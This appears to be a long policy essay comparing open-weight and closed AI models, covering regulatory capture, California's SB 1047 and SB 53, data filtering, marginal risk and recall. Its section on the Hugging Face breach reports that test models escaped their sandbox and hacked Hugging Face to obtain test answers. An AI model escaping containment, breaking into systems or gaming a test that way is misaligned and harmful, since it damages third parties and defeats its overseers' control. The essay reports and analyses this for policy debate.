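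| Limit on training or capability, including a ban on superintelligence | Can comply | Can comply in the same way | Not bound without an agreement between governments |
| Wait before using a model for AI research | Can comply and still sell the model | Can comply, but rivals can use the model as soon as it publishes the weights | Not bound |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Can comply | Can comply, but evaluators can't see what others do with published weights | Only if it or its government agrees |
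| Tests before release | Can comply, with its safeguards counted in its favour | Can comply, but must pass without safeguards that users can remove | Can publish anyway; American hosts may have to refuse the model |
| Incident reports and liability after release | Can monitor use and report incidents | Sees little of the use; courts must divide the blame with people who modify the model | Hard to enforce except against local hosts and customers |
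| Shutdown order | Can comply | Can switch off its own service but not other copies | Not bound; the government can order only local hosts to stop |

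## The argument that safety limits protect established firms

Many smaller AI companies and open-source developers think safety rules would mostly protect the companies already in the lead. Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain. The argument works if the leading labs help write the rules and complying costs their rivals more than it costs them, even if nobody is lying about the dangers of AI.

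### Stigler's theory of regulation

The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it to suit themselves. Governments can compel people and companies can't, so an industry has a lot to gain from a government's help. Stigler listed four kinds of help: subsidies, control over who may enter the industry, fixed prices, and measures that hold back substitutes for the industry's product or promote its complements. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

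Industries often get the rules they want because each company has a lot at stake, while millions of customers each lose too little to bother fighting. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were competing with the railways for freight. Both private interests and a real public purpose had shaped the limits. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a state would if it cared only about protecting its roads.

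For a company that sells access to closed models, a free model is the margarine.

### How safety rules could shut out rivals

Writing and enforcing rules for frontier models takes knowledge that few people outside the leading labs have. In July, according to thezvi, the White House sent a draft of its framework for testing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each lab could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

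Rules also cost money to follow, and a small developer needs almost as many lawyers, testers and security staff as a large one. The American Innovators Network's *America's Little Tech Imperative*, a lobbying document for start-ups, warns that complex requirements "can suffocate startups". If a compliance programme cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its latest quarterly pace, but 40% of the revenue of a lab that brings in $50 million.

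Some duties are a problem for open-weight developers of any size. The Spanish technology site Xataka argues that a closed lab could easily do almost everything in Amodei's September plan and an open one could do almost none of it. A closed lab can certify that its model is safe because it controls every copy, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Open-weight developers can comply with rules that apply before release, but Xataka is right about duties to restrict a model afterwards.

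If such duties pushed free models out of the market, customers would lose their cheapest option. Xataka reports that output from DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 150 times less than output from GPT-5.5. It also notes that an antitrust waiver would let the American frontier labs agree on limits that others would have to follow. Mistral, which recently raised €3 billion, would have no say in those limits. American and European open developers would slow down, while anyone could still use the Chinese models already on millions of machines.

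### The open-weights letter and the startups' letter

The signatories of the July letter published by Microsoft make the competition argument without accusing anyone. They say that open weights let many organisations build and adapt advanced models, which creates competition among developers and among the companies that supply chips, cloud services and applications. Keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models, they argue, weakens competition and leaves critical technology to a few providers. They also argue that customers who hold the weights can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions", but they accept protections against demonstrable harms.

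The claim about control is the stronger of the two. A company that builds on a closed model loses it if the provider withdraws it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June, while a company that builds on K3 can move to another host. But most of these companies still depend on whoever owns the chips, and open weights don't make that ownership less concentrated. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that five companies, including Meta, own two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

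The letter had 25 signatories at launch and 235 by 2 August, according to AI Central and Willison. Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), even though both sell mostly closed models. The later list also includes Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. That left Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had not signed, and critics took its absence as a sign that it wanted restrictions to protect its business. The signatures of OpenAI and Google suggest that not all closed labs want to suppress free models, though signing required little of them because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

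The Little Tech Association made a more pointed argument two days earlier, in a letter opposing a possible ban on Chinese open-weight models. It wrote on behalf of start-ups that mostly build products on other companies' models. According to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, the association argued that American start-ups need strong American open models as well as access to foreign ones, and that a ban on downloads would not stop the models from spreading. It asked for narrow safeguards instead. One member, Suhail Doshi, told Politico that a ban would close hundreds of companies at once and be great for Anthropic.

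Doshi's prediction about who would gain is plausible, since many start-ups would have to go back to paying a closed lab. But a ban on foreign models is a different policy from a safety test or a limit on training, and Anthropic opposed it. Amodei may have given up little by refusing to support it, because Politico's sources said senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

### Zuckerberg and the critics of a freeze

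Mark Zuckerberg joined in a few days later in an interview with the Financial Times. Constantin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, reports that he called a ban on those models ineffective and wanted the United States to fix the bottlenecks holding back its own. He also criticised rivals who press governments to restrict frontier models, because he thinks this puts power in too few hands. In August he went further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, rejecting the view that the dangers of AI can be managed only through "an extreme concentration of power". He wrote that hoping an absolute power will be kind to people has historically not worked out well.

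Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company controlling access to frontier models can start to see itself as the governor of the technology as well as its builder. He thinks many of the people running the labs are thoughtful, but that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. This concern would remain even if closed models were cheap.

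When Amodei called for pacing in September, Zuckerberg replied that the industry didn't need to coordinate. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that each lab should take the time it needs when it sees a problem, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". According to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he also said that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He supported independent evaluators and urged labs to devote most of their computing to products.

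These incentives work best when the harm falls on the customer. In July's break-in the victim was Hugging Face, and the model responsible was not on sale, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by choosing another product. Liability could cover this kind of harm, but only if the victim can trace it and the company can pay. It would do little to deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

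In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller developers argued against a general freeze. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, estimates the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model now would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a "privately coordinated slowdown" because it would lock in the advantage of labs that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out rivals would have to sell to an established firm or close.

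Whether they are right depends on who has to stop. If every developer stops, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind while the freeze lasts, and customers have no reason to switch to it. If only the leaders stop and the institute keeps its pace, it catches up in about six months. Amodei has said he wants to slow the best models without constraining those catching up. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants something closer to what Bellamy fears, a freeze negotiated with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can be sure that people will stay in control of them.

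In September, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development that would delay improvements to paid subscriptions. They are alleging a cartel, which companies can form without a regulator's help. The American Conservative links cartels to government policy with an example from the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, a federal agency that let industries coordinate. The magazine thinks Amodei's antitrust waiver would let AI companies do the same, and that pacing would let the labs cut their training budgets without fear of a more aggressive rival.

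It also compares lab inspections to the published freight rates that American railway companies lobbied for, which let them catch any railway secretly undercutting the others. The comparison shows how hard it is to judge such an agreement from its design, because labs that honestly want to pause together need to check for cheating, just as a cartel does. But a cartel fails if outsiders can sell the same thing for less. If the closed labs stopped improving and open-weight developers carried on, customers would have a free equivalent within months. The labs would profit from a long slowdown only if it also held back Moonshot and other followers, which an agreement with China could do.

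### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California tried to regulate frontier models two years before these arguments, and the dispute over open models was very similar. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan and protect the model against theft before training it
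- be able to shut the model down completely
- test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
- withhold it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Open-source developers objected most to the shutdown duty and to responsibility for modified copies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared somebody could switch it off. An amendment had already addressed much of this concern by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. Responsibility for modified copies was harder to fix. A later version of the bill made the original developer answerable for what others did with its model unless those others had spent at least $10 million on further training. Meta,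 which then published its best models, faced a legal risk that a closed lab could reduce by monitoring its customers. It was unclear what "reasonable care", the standard in the final bill, would mean for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

Most of the companies that a capture theory would expect to support the bill opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Anthropic's role fits the theory a little better because the changes made the bill less demanding for Anthropic, but they did the same for every other company it covered.

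Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky. Xataka later described the veto as a response to the bill's effect on small developers and open source, but these were not the reasons Newsom gave. A law that followed his first objection would cover more small models, many of them open, so the veto may not have helped the bill's open-source critics.

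Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to suggest an alternative, and a year later he signed SB 53. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law has no shutdown requirement, no yearly audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but they remain free to release weights.

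SB 53 shows that legislators can write a safety law that an open-weight developer can follow. But they did it partly by removing the power to stop a release, so the law would do little about a model that is too dangerous to publish.

### Thresholds and duties that fall on closed labs

Supporters of safety rules respond to the worry about fixed costs by pointing to revenue thresholds. If a rule applies only to companies above a certain revenue, compliance can take up no more of a company's revenue than its cost divided by that threshold. The $20 million programme above would take at most 4% of a company's revenue under SB 53's $500 million threshold, and at most 0.4% under the $5 billion threshold for independent verification in July's FRONTIER Act.

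Mid-sized companies are the most exposed because they are large enough for the rules to apply but too small to shape them. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever they earn. Mistral would meet that test if it spent its new €3 billion on research over three years. The $20 million would then be nearly 2% of its research budget, a burden but not enough to drive it out of the market. A long wait for approval could hurt it more, especially if testers needed extra time to examine a model without the safeguards that users could remove.

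So far, governments have put the heaviest duties on closed labs. The June order restricted Anthropic's newest models. OT (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety testing, and NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* describes the White House's pre-release review as covering only the most powerful closed systems. thezvi thinks the AI Kill Switch Act also leaves out open models, because it applies to models that a company hosts. If so, Anthropic would have to maintain an off switch and Moonshot would not. Open-source advocates reasonably worry that Congress could later change the definition and leave them unable to comply, but this is an objection to a possible future law.

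### What would show capture

Critics often conclude that a rule is bad because Anthropic would benefit from it. The American Conservative uses a phrase from economics, "bootleggers and Baptists", for alliances between people who support a law on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked having no legal competition that day. The bootleggers' profits don't settle whether the bans were a good idea.

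A safety rule can benefit an established firm and still be justified. DuPont, then the largest maker of the CFC gases that destroy the ozone layer, resisted limits for years. It supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from replacements. The ozone layer needed protecting whatever DuPont's interests were, and the treaty that followed worked. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) likewise separates the case for open AI from the person making it, since its headline also calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust to deliver it.

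Companies that advocate open models have commercial interests too, since they sell chips, servers or advertising. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for "Little Tech", counts the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its partners. Stigler's theory applies to these advocates as well as to Anthropic. The July letter's signatories asked governments to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies sell that computing, so they were asking for public money that would increase demand for their own products. This doesn't make the request a bad one, since researchers do lack computing.

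The details of a rule would give better evidence of capture. One sign would be a rule much broader than the danger it is meant to address, such as a safety law that covered small open models with no dangerous abilities. Another would be a company asking for limits on its rivals while resisting the same limits on itself. Amodei's proposals are mixed on this test. Safety tests and pacing would apply to Anthropic too, but controls on chips and distillation burden it very little and hurt the developers that compete with it on price. He argues that democracies can't risk slowing down without these controls, and he may be right, but the controls deserve more suspicion than his other proposals.

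Records of who drafted a rule are more useful than guesses about motives. *AI #191*, by thezvi, reports that in October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Yank-Jacobs writes that Zuckerberg wrote the White House accord that the leading companies signed in September, which has no penalties. Both episodes show companies trying to write their own rules, and both suggest that the resulting rules are too soft. They fit Stigler's general claim that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, but they don't support the argument that strict rules crush small rivals. A leaked draft that lowered the thresholds, or made developers responsible for every downloaded copy, would support that argument.

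Karpf also thinks the rules are too soft. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. He wants the government to require and enforce inspections, as it does in banking, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If he is right, the remedy for regulatory capture is a regulator that doesn't depend on the labs for money or staff, and fewer rules would make the problem worse.

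The most direct way to test this argument is to look at what happens to competitors after a rule takes effect. Stigler's theory predicts that fewer companies will enter the market and that prices will stay higher than they would without the rule. SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and the use of open-weight models through Vercel has grown sharply since then. This is only weak evidence that safety laws don't harm competition, because SB 53 requires so little of open-weight developers. A law requiring approval before release would be a much better test, but Congress has not passed one.

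## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Some supporters of open models also argue that publishing weights makes AI safer. In the July letter that Microsoft published, the signatories wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

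Dario Amodei answered on 27 July on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop and would help attackers more than defenders. He wrote that developers can't withdraw published weights and can hardly monitor how people use them. He argued that the mandatory tests he was asking for should settle how dangerous a model is.

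Supporters of open release make four separate claims: that outsiders can inspect and repair open models, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, that a release adds little to existing risks, and that restrictions come too late because people have already copied the weights.

### Inspection and repair

The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where anyone can read the code, report a flaw and propose a fix. Researchers gain a lot from having the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call weights essential for several kinds of research on AI security, safety and the inner workings of models. They also point out that closed labs regularly retire old models, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them, and that these labs' safety filters can block legitimate research, such as simulations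 of abusive behaviour.

Weights are less informative than source code, though. Nobody can read them line by line, so outsiders learn about a model largely by testing it. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers also need the training data to trace the source of a bias or to check whether the test questions were in it. Few developers publish that data. Weights also don't show how people use a model. Closed labs can look for misuse in their logs, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that they already find attempted cyber and biological attacks there. The developer of a downloaded model can't see this activity unless a hosting company shares the information.

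Whether people install a fix depends on whom the flaw hurts. The owner of a web server installs a security fix because the flaw endangers their own data. A hospital that uses an open model has the same reason to adopt a version that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses. But if the flaw is that the model helps with attacks, it endangers other people, and an attacker will keep the old copy. Users can also remove an open model's guardrails. Guardrails on closed models fail too, but Artzi compares the difference to that between "leaving the pistol on the table and locking it in the cabinet".

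### Building safeguards in during training

Guardrails are removable because they mostly change how a model responds, while the knowledge stays in its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could keep that knowledge out of the weights. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from all the data, and others from data without documents on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. To filter the data, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This step cleared more than 90% of the documents with little computing. In one version, a small AI classifier then read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing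 as the training.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the risky subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

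However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined methods. The models were also tiny compared with current ones such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. The researchers tested knowledge with exam-style questions, which don't directly measure whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

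Companies already filter their own training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model, and Moonshot later did something similar with cybersecurity data for K3.1 Pro. Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and the labs that could afford it keep their training methods secret.

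Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both versions from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from every virology paper in the training data, while the main network learns from only some of them. Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned about virology.

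Researchers built an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Each module could be turned on or off, so one training run gave 16 possible versions. Deleting a module limited the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it. In models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between versions with and without a module grew with model size.

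The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same level. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model without one topic's module did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through, because general skill with stories carries over. This carry-over also makes it hard to remove any subject that overlaps heavily with the rest of what a model knows.

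With GRAM, a developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and offer the full model to vetted laboratories through its own service. Amodei named this research as a reason to think open models could become safer. But nobody has tested GRAM on a frontier-sized model and no Anthropic product uses it, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM's resistance to relearning with only about half a million tokens of further training, 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the deleted knowledge.

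Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who would use it well. Few users need to know how a virus becomes more infectious, and those who do could apply to a vetted service. But almost every company needs help finding flaws in its own software. A model without hacking knowledge would be safer to publish but much less useful to security teams, one of which badly needed a model with that knowledge in July.

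### The Hugging Face breach

In that month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with program packages (OpenAI, 2026). They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, then broke into its systems to get them. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

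The intruders ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's network, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI models that sort the company's security alerts detected an intrusion before the company knew who was behind it. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither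 the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is a platform for sharing models, said the incident proved that AI safety would be "solved in the open". The facts support a narrower claim, that GLM-5.2 gave the security team a capable model immediately, without anyone's permission. The company also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised others to have a model ready before an attack.

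Better access to closed models could also have solved the problem. Security researchers had already complained that the guardrails on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 blocked their defensive work, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. A company that joined such a programme in advance might not need an open model in an emergency, but most companies that are attacked won't have joined one.

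The attackers in this case were closed models, so the breach is weak evidence about how much published weights help attackers, but good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't contain a model when its developer has turned off the safeguards. Artzi mentions that dealing with a closed developer had one advantage, since Hugging Face had a company to hold liable. If an anonymous criminal had run downloaded weights, Hugging Face would have had nobody to hold liable.

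### Attack and defence with the same tools

Criminals were soon using open models for real attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks attacks have become cheaper mainly because hacking frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, designed for security testing, direct AI agents to probe a target's defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The security firm Infrawatch has found 8,105 machines running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

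The NCSC had forecast in an earlier report that most hacking groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, so the trend is no surprise. The November findings were also fairly reassuring about its severity. Attackers exploited old weaknesses such as leaked credentials and badly configured services. Their tools were easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Among other measures, it suggests planting false credentials that no legitimate user would touch, so that an agent can be detected when it tries them.

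The July letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They are right, but defenders can't use the same model as freely as attackers can. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the main obstacles to automated defence are organisational. A bank can't let an agent change its live payment system until it knows what might break, while a criminal loses nothing if an agent breaks something. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

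In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues were more hopeful about automated searches for software flaws. They thought defenders would benefit more than attackers because defenders have better access to the systems they protect. But they assumed that defenders would also keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Open release makes the first assumption less likely to hold because attackers get the same tool on the same day. Chismon's comments cast doubt on the second.

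A closed developer can give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to only a handful of large software companies. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, after finding 22 in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions differ, but the gap is large enough that the newer model was probably much better at finding vulnerabilities. An open-weight developer could also share a model with defenders before publishing it, but their advantage would end on the day of publication. With closed access, though, the developer decides who gets help, and small firms are unlikely to be a priority.

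In biology, defence is far slower. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated covid vaccines. A public health agency with a model as good as the attacker's would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

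His assumption about how easily models could help an attacker is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They also thought information might not be the main barrier. But those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

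### Marginal risk

People who say that open release adds little danger usually rely on the concept of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues defined in their 2024 paper. It is the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but so can the internet. Their framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps:

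1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Most of the studies had skipped steps, so they didn't show how much risk open models added, which doesn't mean the risk was low. People had already used open image models to make huge numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people. This was possible with Photoshop, but it becomes easy for anyone once someone has adapted an open model to depict a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence, however, that attackers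 had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws.

The NCSC's findings now suggest that open models do help attackers. But the agency also mentioned illegally resold API access, so the findings don't show how large the marginal risk is. A free model mostly saves money for a criminal who would otherwise have bought resold access to a closed one.

Governments have also measured the models' hacking ability directly. The fullest published comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American testing centres made before Moonshot published the weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so the step count isn't proportional to ability.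 In a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models achieved 20 full exploits and neither open model achieved any, The Decoder reports.

The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 could do less well in a real attack. But *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive work in the tests. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

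K3's marginal risk depends on what the attacker could use instead. With K3, someone who already had GLM-5.2 could get six steps further on average, while someone with unrestricted access to the best closed models would gain only a lower price. Most attackers are in between, since closed providers refuse many requests and watch for abuse. As open models approach the frontier, attackers whom the closed labs refuse gain more from each release. If an open model became the best available, everything new it could do would count toward its marginal risk.

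Open models have been getting closer to the frontier. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was the strongest Chinese model but lagged behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. UK AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether they will match later jumps such as Mythos Preview. Andrew Strait, an official at the institute, had said in June that open models could soon gain similar abilities, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

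For hacking, much of the marginal risk of open models is that defenders have less time. If attackers get an ability four months after the closed labs introduce it, defenders have four months to find and fix the flaws it exposes. The Decoder reports that the British institute is worried about how short this period has become.

The choice of baseline also matters when releases come one after another. Suppose ten open models each raise an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by two percentage points, together taking it from 1% to 21%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little to the one before. If only the tenth developer holds back, the chance is two points lower, so the two-point figure is the right one for that developer's decision. A government considering a rule for all ten should look at the full 20 points. Open-source advocates tend to use the two-point figure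 and safety advocates the 20-point one, even when both accept the same evidence.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Published weights cannot be recalled, which matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model will help attackers do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders have adapted. If the developer sells access, it notices the problem after a month and withdraws the model, but if it publishes the weights, the damage continues until defenders have adapted. The table gives the expected damage in billions of dollars, including a case in which the developer withdraws its model but a rival publishes an equally dangerous one three months after the first model's launch.

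| Time defenders need | Access sold, then withdrawn | Withdrawn, but a rival publishes | Weights published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 24 months | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

If defenders need only two months, publishing the weights adds $0.1 billion of expected damage, and the benefits of a free model could easily outweigh that. If they need two years, it adds $2.3 billion. But if a rival publishes anyway, the careful developer prevents only $0.2 billion of damage by withdrawing its model. This is a serious argument that restrictions are futile, but it doesn't support leaving everyone free to publish, because a rule that also bound the rival would prevent the full $2.3 billion. The example also favors the closed developer, which might not notice misuse and might have its weights stolen, and it couldn't recall stolen weights.

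The usual futility argument is that people have already copied the weights. This is true of K3 and every earlier open model, but not of unreleased models. British and American testers examined K3 before its release, and Moonshot could still have changed its plans when they finished.

Governments and companies can limit harm from existing copies in other ways. Popular image models can run on a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to contain them, but that governments and platforms can still crack down on versions adapted to make abusive images and on the images themselves. Most people use very large language models through a host, so they suggest that developers work with hosts to monitor use. This monitoring will catch less over time, as models small enough to run without a host become more capable.

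### Which claims fit which harms

| Kind of harm | Where open release helps | Where it adds risk or makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and bias that hurt the user | Outsiders can find flaws, and users want the fixes | Without the training data, the cause may stay unknown |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Little | Open models clearly added to this harm, and containing existing ones is too late |
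| Cyberattacks on known weaknesses | Defenders get a private model without needing permission | Attacks become cheaper and faster, though basic security stops most of them |
| Cyberattacks using undiscovered flaws | Smaller defenders can search their own systems | A release shortens the head start that defenders get from closed models |
| Biological weapons | Vaccine research, which vetted access could also support | Defence takes years, so a recall matters most; nobody knows how much current models help an attacker |

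Developers can act on these differences. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publication sacrifices little, and a vetted service can still provide it to the researchers who need it. Amodei's objections to open release are strongest on biology, which is also where an open-weight developer can do most to answer them. Cyber abilities are a harder choice because defenders want them too. K3.1 Pro's weaker hacking skills are a loss to companies in Hugging Face's position as well as to criminals.

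Amodei also mentions alignment problems, such as models that pursue a goal by breaking rules. Researchers anywhere can study such behaviour in a model whose weights are published. After the July breach, OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what its models had done, and other researchers had to rely on what those groups and OpenAI chose to publish. But OpenAI could deactivate the research model and encrypt its weights, which Moonshot can no longer do with K3.

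## Requiring open release as a way to slow AI

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for pacing, Jake Gold asked him in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) to support a different law, one requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold builds AI infrastructure and helped launch the social network Bluesky. Under his proposal, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on launch day, and OpenAI would have had to do the same for Astra. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still get access to them.

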